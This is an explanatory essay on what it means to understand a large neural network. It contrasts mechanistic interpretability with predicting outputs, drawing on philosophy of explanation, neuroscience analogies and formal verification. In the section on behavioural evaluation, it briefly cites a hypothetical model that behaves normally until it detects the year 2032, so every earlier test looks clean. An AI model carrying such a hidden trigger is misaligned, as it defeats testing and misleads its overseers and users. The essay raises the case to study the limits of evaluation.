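# Mechanistic Understanding and Predictability: What It Means to Understand a Large Neural Network

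## What is known about a large model and what is not

A large neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that no person chose. An automatic procedure called training sets those numbers using very large amounts of text, images or other data. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, take in text and produce text.

A person can have two kinds of knowledge about a large neural network. Mechanistic understanding is knowledge of what the network's parts do and how they interact to produce an answer. Predictability concerns only whether someone can tell in advance what the network will output, or at least whether its answer will be right. Someone can have a good deal of either kind and very little of the other. Understanding why requires some knowledge of what the network does when it writes a sentence.

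### How a language model produces text

The units of text in a language model are tokens, which may be whole words or pieces of words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4, whose tokenizer splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 treats 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41", which largely explains why such models can struggle with arithmetic.

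A large neural network computes with two kinds of numbers. Training sets the parameters, or weights, which then stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the intermediate results that the network computes from the weights and a particular prompt, so they change with the prompt. The forward pass is the whole calculation, from the prompt's tokens to a list of probabilities for the next token.

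*The Chinese Room*, from weights.press, gives instructions that a person could follow with a pencil and a calculator to run GPT-1, an early OpenAI model with about 117 million weights. For each token of the prompt, the person looks up 768 numbers in a table with one row for each of the model's 40,478 possible tokens, then adds 768 more that encode the token's position. The resulting lists go through twelve blocks, which have the same layout but different weights. In the first half of a block, called attention, the person scores each token against itself and the tokens before it, and mixes in information from those that score high. This lets information about a noun reach a later "it" that refers to the noun. In the second half, the person expands each list to 3,072 numbers, applies a fixed curve to each number, and compresses the result back to 768. Researchers call each of the 3,072 a neuron.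 After the twelfth block, the person multiplies the last token's list against every row of the original table to get 40,478 scores, or logits, one for each candidate next token.

A formula, the softmax, turns the scores z into probabilities p that add up to one:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

If there were only three candidates, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities would be about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Reaching this point for a single token takes about 116 million multiplications. The clerk, doing one every five seconds for eight hours a day, would need about 55 years, while a computer needs about 30 milliseconds. The booklet gives the clerk's time as 201 days, which is an arithmetic error.

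The clerk's instructions end with writing down the most probable token. Chatbot software usually samples instead, drawing the next token at random in proportion to the probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to different answers. A setting called temperature divides all the scores by a constant before the softmax, and a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn. Halving the temperature in the example raises the first candidate's probability from 0.67 to about 0.87. However the token is chosen, the software adds it to the text and runs the forward pass again, until the answer is complete. An unlikely draw near the beginning can therefore change the rest of the answer.

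Training uses the same forward pass. The weights start out random, and the first predictions are no better than chance. The training program shows the network a piece of real text, say "The cat is on the", and checks what probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The loss, a measure of error, is the negative logarithm of that probability: about 3.0 if "mat" received 0.05, and about 0.7 if it received 0.5. Calculus then gives the gradient, which specifies for each weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. Gradient descent moves every weight w a small step in the direction that lowers the loss L:

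w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

where η is the size of the step. The program repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers usually add further rounds of training in which people compare the model's answers and the program adjusts the weights towards answers of the kind that people prefer. After that the weights are fixed, and a conversation with the finished model does not alter them.

### What the developers have and what they lack

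The developers of a model know its architecture (the layout of the blocks and the operations in them) because they designed it. They have every weight in a file, and they can record every activation and arithmetic step for any prompt, which is more than any neuroscientist can do with a brain. A customer who only sends text to a company's server sees none of this, but only because the customer lacks access. In *The Model, the Mind, and the Brain*, Henry (2026) objects to the common description of AI as a "black box" because being unable to look inside is different from not yet fully understanding what one sees. He compares the situation to that of *C. elegans*, a worm with 302 neurons. Biologists have had its complete wiring diagram since the 1980s and still argue about what the wiring does.

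Nobody designed the algorithms that a large model learns in training, so nobody wrote them down. Gradient descent adjusts a network to predict text better, regardless of how the network does it. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, repeats his colleague Chris Olah's saying that these systems are "grown more than they are built". Developers choose the architecture, the data and the training method, but they don't control exactly which algorithms result. According to Amodei, they also cannot explain at a precise level why the model picks one word over another.

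The missing item is a mechanism, meaning the parts of a system, what each does, and how they interact to produce a behaviour. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that looks for mechanisms in neural networks, mostly describe them in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a pattern in the activations that researchers take to represent something, such as a concept. A circuit is a connected set of internal components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Amodei gives the example of a model asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. One circuit leads from a "Dallas" feature to a "Texas" feature, and another leads from "Texas" and "capital" to "Austin". This explains the answer in a way that a printout of the multiplications behind it would not. When Amodei wrote, Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, Claude 3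 Sonnet. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, and researchers had traced only a few of the millions of circuits he expected.

People have since disagreed publicly about how much is still missing. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the parts of a network are much more legible than the field had believed. From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, he estimates that roughly 90% of neuron "poles" (a neuron's positive and negative sides, counted separately) have one main job. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI put the interpretable share of neurons at about 1.7%. Zvi Mowshowitz warns in *I Can See Everything* that the two figures are not directly comparable. The 2023 project studied an older model, GPT-2 XL, for which Cammarata's new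 estimate is about 70%, based on a random sample of 500 neurons, according to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*. In the same article, Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, cautions that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does and still be unable to guarantee a complete picture, since a harmless-looking neuron could play a part in something quite different when it fires together with others.

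Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a research organisation, holds that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a second-hand summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. This is far lower than Cammarata's 90%, but the two figures conflict less than they seem to, because Cammarata's is about the model's parts, meaning what each neuron responds to, and Hilton's is about how the model works. Cammarata calls his essay a working hypothesis, so for now it is safest to treat the 90% as a promising claim about parts.

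The other large gap is how a model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried. GPT-1's vocabulary allows about 10⁹² different sequences of twenty tokens, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, and modern prompts run to many thousands of tokens. Any test covers a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, and behavior on the rest has to be inferred. That inference can fail even when the inputs change only slightly. In the second part of their *Philosophical Introduction*, Millière and Buckner (2024) describe how one researcher gave GPT-3 standard puzzles about what a character in a story falsely believes, and it did about as well as nine-year-old children. Another researcher then altered the puzzles slightly, without changing the reasoning required, and performance fell sharply. There is also no theory that can make up for the limits of testing. *Automation Without Understanding*,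 an essay of July 2026, notes that mathematicians have no systematic account of how large networks form internal concepts, or of which forms of reasoning will appear at a given scale.

### "Only matrix multiplication" and "nobody understands it"

These two remarks are compatible, though people often present them as if one had to be false. The first is close to literally true, since apart from the fixed curves, the softmax and some rescaling, the clerk with the pencil does little except multiply lists of numbers by tables of numbers. But that describes the individual operations, and "nobody understands it" is about what billions of them do together when arranged in this particular way. Similarly, someone can know how chess pieces move and have no idea why a grandmaster gave up a rook.

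Millière and Buckner use the term "Redescription Fallacy" for the mistake of arguing that a system lacks a capacity because its workings can be described in simple, low-level terms. In their example, it would be silly to argue that a piano cannot produce harmony because it is just a collection of hammers striking strings, since harmony depends on how the hammers and strings are organised. The claim that a language model is "just" a next-token predictor makes the same mistake. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, 2024) grants that engineers build these models to predict the next token and train them on their success at it, but objects to the "just". Next-token prediction is the task the network is trained on, and many different computations could perform it. Millière and Buckner also consider a complete mathematical description of a model as one giant function useless, on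 its own, for explaining what the model does in a specific context.

The claim that nobody understands neural networks is fair for the largest models taken as a whole, but not for small networks. *Computation, not weight access*, a paper of November 2026, cites an earlier demonstration in which GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read small networks from their raw weights alone. It edited larger language models by experiment, using code and repeated evaluation.

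### Four things one might want to predict

Whether anyone can predict what a model will do depends on which of at least four things they want to predict. Suppose a pharmacist asks a model whether a patient can safely take two drugs together.

The exact wording of a reply is the hardest thing to predict about a model. Anyone with the weights, the prompt and the record of the random draws can obtain it by running the model, apart from small rounding differences between machines. Useful prediction means finding the wording without running the model, and nobody has a general method for doing that for a reply of several hundred tokens.

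The pharmacist hardly cares about the exact words. Correctness on a given input is much coarser than exact wording, since thousands of different replies would be correct. A forecaster may therefore be able to predict that the model will answer a question correctly without being able to predict a single sentence of the answer. Correctness and how often the model recommends seeing a doctor are both output characteristics, which are properties of what a model outputs.

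A hospital that is thinking of buying the system would want to know what share of the questions its pharmacists send in a year will receive a dangerous answer. That rate depends on the mix of inputs, and a pharmacist who knows that 2% of answers are bad still cannot tell whether the one on the screen is. The usual way to estimate a rate is behavioural evaluation, which means judging a model by its outputs on chosen inputs, without looking inside. This works well for common failures. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) addresses failures so rare that random sampling will not find any, but which may still matter because they can become much more frequent when circumstances change.

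Inputs are in-distribution when they resemble those on which the model was trained or tested, and out-of-distribution when they differ in some systematic way, such as questions about a drug that came on the market last month or messages from users trying to trick the system. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032, so every test before then would give a clean result. A better-studied case is SCAN, a set of simple commands such as "jump twice", which a network has to translate into actions (JUMP JUMP). The training set contains some combinations of words, while others, including longer ones, are kept for the test. Millière and Buckner report that early networks did far worse on the test than in training, although many later ones reached good or even perfect scores after changes to their design or training data. Failure out of distribution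 is therefore not inevitable, but the early results show that success under familiar conditions does not guarantee success under new ones.

### Mechanism against prediction

There is nothing peculiar to AI in having one kind of knowledge without the other, and familiar examples exist for every combination.

| | Behaviour predictable | Behaviour unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| **Mechanism known** | Eclipses: astronomers calculate them from the motions of the Earth and the Moon, centuries ahead | The double pendulum: the equations are short and exact, but its position after a while is beyond forecasting |
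| **Mechanism unknown** | Tides before Newton: tables gave the time of high water, and nobody could explain why it came | Ball lightning: there is no agreed explanation, and nobody can tell when or where it will appear |

People made early tide tables from records and the phases of the moon. One for London Bridge survives from the thirteenth century, some four hundred years before Newton published his theory of gravitation. A tide table for one quay is of no use at a port with a different coastline, and it can fail at the same quay after engineers dredge the channel. A user can't tell from the tide table that either problem exists. Babylonian astronomers similarly forecast eclipses from a cycle of about eighteen years, long before anyone had the right account of the solar system. The cell a phenomenon belongs in depends on what people know at the time.

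The double pendulum, one rod hanging from the end of another, fails in the opposite way. Its physics is fully understood, but two releases that differ very slightly soon lead to entirely different swings. The same equations still give its total energy at any moment, if friction is ignored. Whether it belongs in the left-hand or right-hand column therefore depends on which quantity is being predicted.

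Different aspects of a large language model's behaviour also belong in different cells of the table. Its error rate on questions like those in a large test can often be predicted quite well without knowing the mechanism, as with tide tables. The exact wording of a long sampled reply is in the right-hand column because it cannot be predicted. Researchers know part of the mechanism for a few behaviours, such as the step from Dallas to Austin, but it is not yet clear how much this helps with prediction. Behaviour under untested conditions mostly belongs with ball lightning, where both the mechanism and reliable predictions are missing. This behaviour is often what matters most to someone about to give the model a serious job.

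People rely on things they cannot explain. Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* compares large models to the steam engine, which people used long before they understood how it worked. Some of those engines' boilers exploded. The question is therefore which kind of knowledge, of the mechanism or of the behaviour, would justify relying on a large model when a wrong output would do serious harm, and for which of the four targets anyone can get that knowledge.

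## Explanation and prediction as tests of understanding

To say which kind of knowledge would justify relying on a model, we first need a standard for when a person understands a system. Philosophers and scientists have proposed several, some long before large neural networks existed, and they disagree about how much prediction matters. A pocket calculator is a useful test case because engineers know every part of it and anyone can check its answers on paper. The calculator considered here performs the four basic operations, shows eight digits and discards any further ones.

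### The symmetry thesis

Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treated explanation and prediction as the same kind of argument. Modern discussion of scientific explanation really begins with their model, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation*. The premises are statements about the particular circumstances (C) and general laws (L), and the conclusion describes the event (E):

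C₁, …, Cₖ and L₁, …, Lᵣ, therefore E

When someone puts a mercury thermometer in hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The glass warms first and expands, which gives the mercury more room. Then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands more than glass does. The laws of thermal expansion and the facts about this thermometer together entail the drop and the rise. Hempel and Oppenheim required that the premises of an explanation entail the event, include laws that the argument needs, and be testable and true.

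For Hempel and Oppenheim, explanation and prediction differ only in whether people already know of the event when they construct the argument. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. It implies that an explanation is not fully adequate unless someone who had its premises beforehand could have predicted the event. "The car overturned because a tyre burst" fails this test, since nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone.

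The calculator passes this test easily. All calculators of this model display the product when someone multiplies two small whole numbers, and someone entered 7 × 8 on one of them, so it displayed 56. The argument is valid and the prediction reliable, but neither shows how the calculator gets 56. The same problem arises with laws of nature, so it would not help a defender to reply that a generalisation about one manufacturer's product is not such a law.

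Salmon (1989), in *Four Decades of Scientific Explanation*, collects the best-known cases. One of them is about a flagpole of height h, which casts a shadow of length s when the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon:

s = h / tan θ

With the sun at 30 degrees, a 10-metre pole casts a shadow of about 17.3 metres, and the pole's height helps to explain that length. Anyone who measures the shadow and knows the sun's angle can also deduce that the pole is 10 metres high. But the shadow does not explain the pole's height, because the pole causes the shadow. Similarly, someone who sees the product 56 on a calculator and knows that the first number was 7 can deduce that the second was 8, but the 56 does not explain why anybody pressed 8.

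People can predict a storm from a sharp fall in a barometer's reading, but the fall does not explain the storm, because conditions in the atmosphere cause both. Similarly, if people press the same keys on two identical calculators, they can predict either display perfectly from the other, but neither display explains anything about the other.

Salmon separates two claims within the symmetry thesis. The barometer and the tide tables that sailors used before Newton are counterexamples to the claim that every prediction could serve as an explanation. The other claim, that every explanation could have served as a prediction, holds where the event follows logically from the premises but fails where the explanation depends on a statistical law. Paresis, a late form of syphilis, occurs only in people whose syphilis has gone untreated, and in only about a quarter of them. The right forecast for any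 one such patient is that paresis will not develop, yet when it does, the untreated syphilis explains it. Similarly, if a token in sampled text had a probability of 0.05, the right forecast was that it would not appear, even if someone can explain afterwards why it had that probability.

Under the symmetry thesis, what someone must be able to predict depends on how they describe the event. Explaining why a model wrote one exact reply requires premises from which the exact wording follows, while explaining why its answer about two drugs was wrong only requires premises from which the error follows.

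### Knowing the parts

The flagpole and barometer examples suggest that an explanation has to identify what causes what. In *Thinking about Mechanisms* (2000), the philosophers of science Machamer, Darden and Craver based a standard for explanation on this idea. They describe a mechanism as entities (the parts) and activities (what the parts do), organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to an end condition. On their account, explaining something means describing the mechanism that produces it.

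In the calculator, pressing a key closes a contact, and the chip stores the digit as a group of electrical states. An adding circuit then combines the digits column by column, passing on any carry, and another circuit lights up the segments of the display. The second calculator on the desk is not part of this explanation because it has no effect on the first.

Someone who knows a mechanism can also make predictions that they couldn't make from a record of past answers. For example, they can predict that if an engineer cuts the connection that passes on the carry, 27 + 5 will come out as 22, while 21 + 5 will still be 26. However, as the double pendulum shows, meeting the mechanists' standard doesn't guarantee that someone can forecast any particular output. Of the four targets, the standard is most relevant to behaviour under untested conditions, since someone who knows the mechanism should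 be able to say which changes would matter.

### Seeing the consequences without the calculation

Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks argued in 2005 that an oracle, a black box that predicted every observation correctly, would not count as a scientific theory because nobody could grasp how the predictions came about. They proposed a criterion that goes back to the physicist Werner Heisenberg. A theory is intelligible to scientists in a given context if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations (Chirimuuta, 2020, *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*).

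The calculator is an oracle for a child who can press the keys but has never learned to multiply. Someone who knows that it discards everything after the eighth digit can see at once that 1 ÷ 3 × 3 will come out slightly below 1 (the display shows 0.9999999), and that multiplying two very large numbers will produce an error message. Someone who has the full wiring diagram but cannot foresee these results knows the mechanism without finding it intelligible. De Regt's criterion depends on the scientist's training as well as on the theory, so a chip designer may find the same diagram intelligible.

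Gao and Ganguli (2015), in *On Simplicity and Complexity in the Brave New World of Large-Scale Neuroscience*, apply the same criterion to artificial neural networks. They list some things people can say about deep networks without simulating them. One is how the complexity of the functions a network can compute grows with its number of layers. Another is that saddle points, where the loss slopes down in some directions and up in others, dominate the course of learning. These statements hold for whole classes of networks and would not help a pharmacist with a particular answer.

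The criterion requires a rough sense of when a model will be right or wrong, including in circumstances nobody has tried, but it doesn't require predicting the model's exact wording.

### Levels and stances

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr held that a machine that processes information needs more than one description, and he distinguished three levels at which to understand it. The computational level covers what the machine computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers how the machine represents its inputs and outputs, and the steps it takes to get from one to the other. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out those steps. Marr's example was a cash register, but the same levels apply to the calculator. At the computational level, the calculator does arithmetic. At the algorithmic level, it might store decimal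 digits, add the rightmost pair first and carry. At the implementation level, it uses transistors instead of the gears found in older machines.

Each level helps with different predictions. Someone who knows only that the calculator does arithmetic will predict nearly every answer correctly, but will be wrong about 1 ÷ 3 × 3, because the calculator's error there comes from its algorithm. Predicting that the display will fade when the battery runs low requires knowing the implementation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, hold that people formally know essentially everything about how neural networks are implemented but lack explanations at the algorithmic level. The computational level is also less clear than it is for the calculator, since nobody can write a short specification of a language model's correct reply to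 an arbitrary prompt. Exact wording, one of the four targets, can in principle be predicted from the implementation level alone, but only by running the whole calculation. Predicting correctness on unfamiliar inputs depends mostly on the other two levels.

In *The Intentional Stance* (1987), the philosopher Daniel Dennett describes three strategies for predicting what a system will do. From the physical stance, a person predicts a calculator's behaviour from its voltages and materials. From the design stance, they assume that it works as its makers intended and predict that it will show 56 for 7 × 8. From the intentional stance, they treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, and predict that it will do whatever would serve its desires if its beliefs were true. This is more elaborate than a calculator requires, but it is often the only practical way to play against a chess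 computer. A player can't trace the computer's circuits during a game, but can predict that it will capture an undefended queen.

These are shortcuts, and each depends on an assumption that can fail. The design stance doesn't work when a device is broken. It is also weak for a language model, because the developers designed the training, not the resulting algorithm. People usually take the intentional stance towards chatbots, expecting a helpful and well-informed answer and mostly getting one. They are predicting that the answer will be correct, or at least predicting its gist. These predictions are least reliable under unfamiliar conditions, such as the altered false-belief puzzles that GPT-3 got wrong.

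### Simulatability

Machine-learning researchers wanted a standard they could test on actual models. Zachary Lipton, in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2018), calls a model simulatable if a person can take an input and the model's parameters and, in a reasonable time, work through every calculation needed to produce the output. A short decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer, is simulatable. GPT-1 is not, because a person working by hand could not finish even one token in a reasonable time. Lipton points out that no type of model is automatically simulatable, because a huge decision tree can be harder to follow than a small neural network.

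Doshi-Velez and Kim, in *Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017), describe experiments that test explanations. In forward simulation, people receive an explanation and an input and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say how the input would need to change for the output to be different. Simulatability here means the degree to which a person or program, given an explanation, can predict the model's outputs. Any score should be compared with how accurate the predictions are without the explanation. If people guess a model's yes-or-no answers correctly 70% of the time with no explanation and 85% of the time with one, the explanation has improved their accuracy by 15 percentage points.

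Knowing that the calculator does arithmetic and keeps eight digits would let most people predict almost every answer, while a complete chip layout would help very few of them. People who falsely believe that the chip looks up every answer in an enormous stored table will predict the same displays as people who know about the adding circuit. Simulatability therefore does not show that an explanation describes the real mechanism. In experiments on language models too, how well an explanation predicts behavior has not always matched how accurately it describes the causes.

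Lipton's version requires a person to get the exact output, which for a sampled reply would mean getting the random draws right too. In the experiments that Doshi-Velez and Kim describe, the researcher chooses what people must predict, which could be whether the answer is correct. The score applies to inputs like the ones in the experiment and is weak evidence about others.

### The training code and the weights

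All these standards concern understanding the finished system. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, suggest that it may be better to start with how a neural network came about. Fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students learn what those lines do and can adapt them to new problems. After training, the network has millions of weights, and Lillicrap and Kording write that neither they nor anyone they know feels able to say how it tells a cat from a dog.

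Lillicrap and Kording's argument depends on compressibility, or how short a description can be and still work. There are 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, but a player who follows three rules will never lose. Nobody has found a short set of rules for playing the board game Go at the highest level, despite a long history of instruction books. Recognising objects seems to be more like Go, because it draws on many facts that no general principle yields, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns often hold them. Lillicrap and Kording report that researchers could not readily compress networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, below about 100,000 adjustable numbers, and that even the compressed networks were not readable in any meaningful sense.

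Arithmetic, like tic-tac-toe, fits on a page of rules, so the calculator's good results on these tests do not show that a large network could do equally well.

The training code does not include the data, so the code that trains a network to add could be identical to the code that trains one to subtract. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020) discusses describing a network by its architecture, training objective and learning rule, and observes that the dataset is "undeniably non-compact". Lillicrap and Kording accept that most of the information in a trained network comes from the world through the data. They claim that the code helps engineers build and alter such systems, which it plainly does. The code does not predict any of the four targets for a particular trained network, although it may suggest how a change in training would affect overall performance.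 Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism about the weights dates from 2019, before most of the research on features and circuits in language models.

### Whether predictive power costs understanding

If complex subjects need complex models, accurate prediction may make understanding harder. Chirimuuta argues that this has already happened in parts of neuroscience. Her main example is brain-machine interfaces, which record the activity of neurons in the motor cortex and use it to move a cursor or a robotic arm.

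An early method from 1986, the population vector algorithm, assumes that each neuron fires most when the person intends to move in one preferred direction. In its simplest form, the predicted movement m is the sum of the preferred directions dᵢ, each multiplied by that neuron's firing rate rᵢ:

m = Σᵢ rᵢdᵢ

If the "down" neuron fires strongly and the "left" neuron moderately, anyone can see that the arm will move down and a little to the left. The method falsely assumes that the preferred directions are spread evenly, but such linear models remained in use for nearly three decades. Later, a recurrent neural network, which has feedback loops, was faster and more accurate than the best conventional decoder and was less affected by daily changes in the neurons' responses. Its builders cannot describe in words how the network relates firing rates to movement.

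In her second case, researchers trained a network to predict how cells in the retina respond to film of random flicker. The network then made fairly good predictions for film of natural scenes, which older, more intelligible models had failed to do. This is evidence against the common assumption that intelligible models are the ones that generalize to new conditions.

Chirimuuta does not expect better interpretability methods to remove the trade-off. Even if someone recovered the exact equation inside a trained network, it would be nonlinear and have too many terms for anyone to see its consequences by looking at it. She expects the problem to be worst where predictions have to work outside the laboratory, and she limits the claim to complex, nonlinear systems that simple formulas approximate poorly, a description that fits language models fairly well.

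Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, reply that Chirimuuta conflates how easily people understand a model with how much the model helps them understand the brain. In their toy example, a behaviour depends on five factors. Bob's model adds up two of them. He understands it perfectly, but his predictions are poor. Alice's model includes all five with different weights, but she ignores one factor and sometimes makes arithmetic mistakes. Her predictions are still better than Bob's, so Crook and Kästner credit her with more understanding of the behaviour. The example doesn't settle the disagreement, because Alice is ahead only in accuracy, and Chirimuuta disputes that accuracy amounts to understanding.

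An experiment on short-term memory better supports Crook and Kästner's view. Researchers trained some networks with a mechanism that lets connections change strength briefly, and others without it. Both kinds could hold items in memory despite distractions. The networks with the mechanism lost performance more gradually when researchers removed connections, and their activity looked more like activity in the primate prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned something about memory without decoding the weights. Crook and Kästner grant that there may be a trade-off in individual models between predictive success and ease of understanding, and they consider whether complex models deepen understanding in practice an empirical question.

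Their distinction is less reassuring for someone studying a language model, because the network is itself the thing being studied, not a tool for investigating a brain. Any explanation of the network is a simpler model of it, so Chirimuuta's worry applies to the explanation too. The shorter it is, the more of the network's behaviour it will probably get wrong. Crook and Kästner's advice to combine several partial accounts still seems sensible, since one may give a reliable error rate while another identifies the cause of a particular error.

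### Whether the explanation has to be true

An older dispute about what explanations are for lies behind this one. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* says that on a realist interpretation, the things an explanation mentions actually exist. On an epistemic or anti-realist interpretation, they need not exist, as long as they help people organise experience and experimental results. Instrumentalists take this second view of theories, which they regard as tools for making correct predictions. An instrumentalist would accept the story about the calculator's stored table as long as it predicted the displays correctly, while a realist would want to know whether the table exists.

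Chirimuuta falls between the two camps. She values understanding for its own sake, which a strict instrumentalist would not, but she thinks simplified and partly false models often provide it. Some researchers who calculate output statistics directly from a network's weights consider the calculation itself an explanation.

The best-known argument for realism is that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. Ayonrinde and Jaburi first apply this argument to networks, claiming that they predict new data so well that their internal representations must correspond to things in the world. But the population vector algorithm worked for decades on a false assumption, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves allow that a network may rely on memorised answers or faulty rules of thumb. They then apply the argument to people's explanations of networks. If an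 explanation correctly predicts the activations at every layer and the effects of interventions, it would be a remarkable coincidence if it had nothing to do with the real computation. This second use is more convincing because the explanation has to be right at many points between input and output.

Whether an explanation's truth matters in practice depends on what is being predicted. For error rates and correctness on familiar inputs, a false explanation that predicts well is as useful to the instrumentalist as a true one. The true account of the calculator and the false lookup-table account make different predictions when someone enters a number too large for the supposed table or damages the adding circuit. The realist's demand for a true explanation therefore matters most for behaviour out of distribution.

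### A definition of mechanistic interpretability

Ayonrinde and Jaburi side with the realists in their definition of mechanistic interpretability. For them, an explanation of a neural network belongs to the field only if it is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

A model-level explanation covers only the neural network and leaves out the surrounding system, such as the software that samples tokens or lets the model use a search engine. Even a perfect model-level explanation could not predict the exact wording of a sampled reply by itself, because it would give only the next-token probabilities.

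An explanation is "ontic" if its parts really exist. Ayonrinde and Jaburi give the example of a pen that supposedly fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen. This explanation puts causes in the right order, but it is not ontic because the aether does not exist. They adopt three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for when a pattern of activations represents something, such as the state of Texas. The pattern must carry information about Texas. The network must use that information, so that removing it makes performance worse. The pattern must also be able to misrepresent the input, so if researchers insert it while the network processes a prompt about somewhere else, the network should become more likely to treat the prompt as being about Texas.

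A causal-mechanistic explanation goes step by step from cause to effect without gaps, as the account of the calculator's keys, stored digits and carries does. "The cube is heavy because it is made of tungsten" mentions only real things but leaves out the steps. The requirement also excludes correlations, statements of purpose (the heart exists to pump blood) and appeals to a general law, so an argument that met Hempel and Oppenheim's criteria might not qualify.

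An explanation is falsifiable if some possible observation would show it to be wrong. "The chip processes numbers" is compatible with almost any observation. The claim that a particular wire passes on the carry implies that if the wire is cut, the chip will give 22 for 27 + 5, so the claim is false if the display still shows 32.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also separate two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful, over a range of inputs D, to the extent that the intermediate values it predicts match the model's actual activations at each layer:

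sᵢ(x) ≈ aᵢ(x) for every layer i and inputs x in D

where s is what the explanation predicts and a is what the model computes. The story of the stored table is behaviourally faithful to the calculator and fails this stricter test. What the definition requires people to predict is mainly internal, and the next-token probabilities follow from that. Correctness and error rates on inputs in D can then be worked out in principle. But D appears in the definition, so an explanation can be entirely faithful on the inputs that researchers studied and still be wrong about others.

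A full printout of the forward pass for one prompt arguably fits all four adjectives, and even proves that the model gives that output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi do not consider it a good explanation, because it is neither concise nor illuminating. They want explanations that compress what the network does into something a person can follow. They conjecture that such explanations exist for most of the important behaviour of large networks, and call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. They offer no arguments for it and invite others to prove or refute it. Lillicrap and Kording's balloon example is one reason to doubt it.

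## Why having all the weights does not tell you the outputs

Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model on a prompt and read the output, but this shows only what it does with that prompt. A hospital deciding whether to let its pharmacists use the model needs to know how it will answer the prompts they might type, most of which nobody has written yet.

### The number of possible prompts

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. A prompt of 20 tokens has 100,000 options at each of 20 positions, so the number of possible prompts is

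100,000²⁰ = (10⁵)²⁰ = 10¹⁰⁰

The Big Bang was about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds ago. A computer that had run a billion prompts a second since then would have finished about 4 × 10²⁶, which is fewer than one in every 10⁷³ possible prompts.

Nearly all of these prompts are gibberish that no pharmacist would type. But even if only ten tokens made sense at each position, there would be 10²⁰ prompts, and the same computer would need more than 3,000 years to run them all. At 40 tokens, which is a sentence or two, there would be 10⁴⁰.

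Testers can run a random sample of prompts to estimate how often the model fails, but they still won't know which untested prompts it will fail on. Ruling out a failure altogether would require a proof that covers every input.

### Proving something about every input

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues tried to produce such proofs for 45 small networks from a prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network takes five measurements, such as the distance to another aircraft, and scores five pieces of advice, from "clear of conflict" to "strong right". Engineers had tested such systems in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered this insufficient because the measurements vary continuously, so a fault could lie between two tested points.

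The neurons in these networks are rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero:

ReLU(x) = max(0, x)

Each ReLU is therefore either active or inactive. If someone fixes the state of every ReLU, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, and standard methods can quickly find whether a linear formula ever breaks a given limit. The trouble is that n ReLUs have 2ⁿ combinations of states. Katz and colleagues illustrate their method on a tiny network with one input and two ReLUs, which amounts to

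y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)

Suppose y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), and we want to prove that y never exceeds 5 when x is between −5 and 5. We can check each combination of active and inactive ReLUs. If only the first is active, y = x. If only the second is active, y = −(−x), which is also x. If neither is active, x and y are both zero. They can't both be active, because x and −x can't both be positive. So y always equals x, and it never exceeds 5 in this range. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which gives about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations.

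Katz and colleagues proved that checking even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether any permitted input makes the network break a stated rule. If someone supplies such an input, running the network once confirms it. Problems whose solutions are this easy to check belong to a class called NP, and the NP-complete problems are the hardest in it. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, where "fast" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-complete problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

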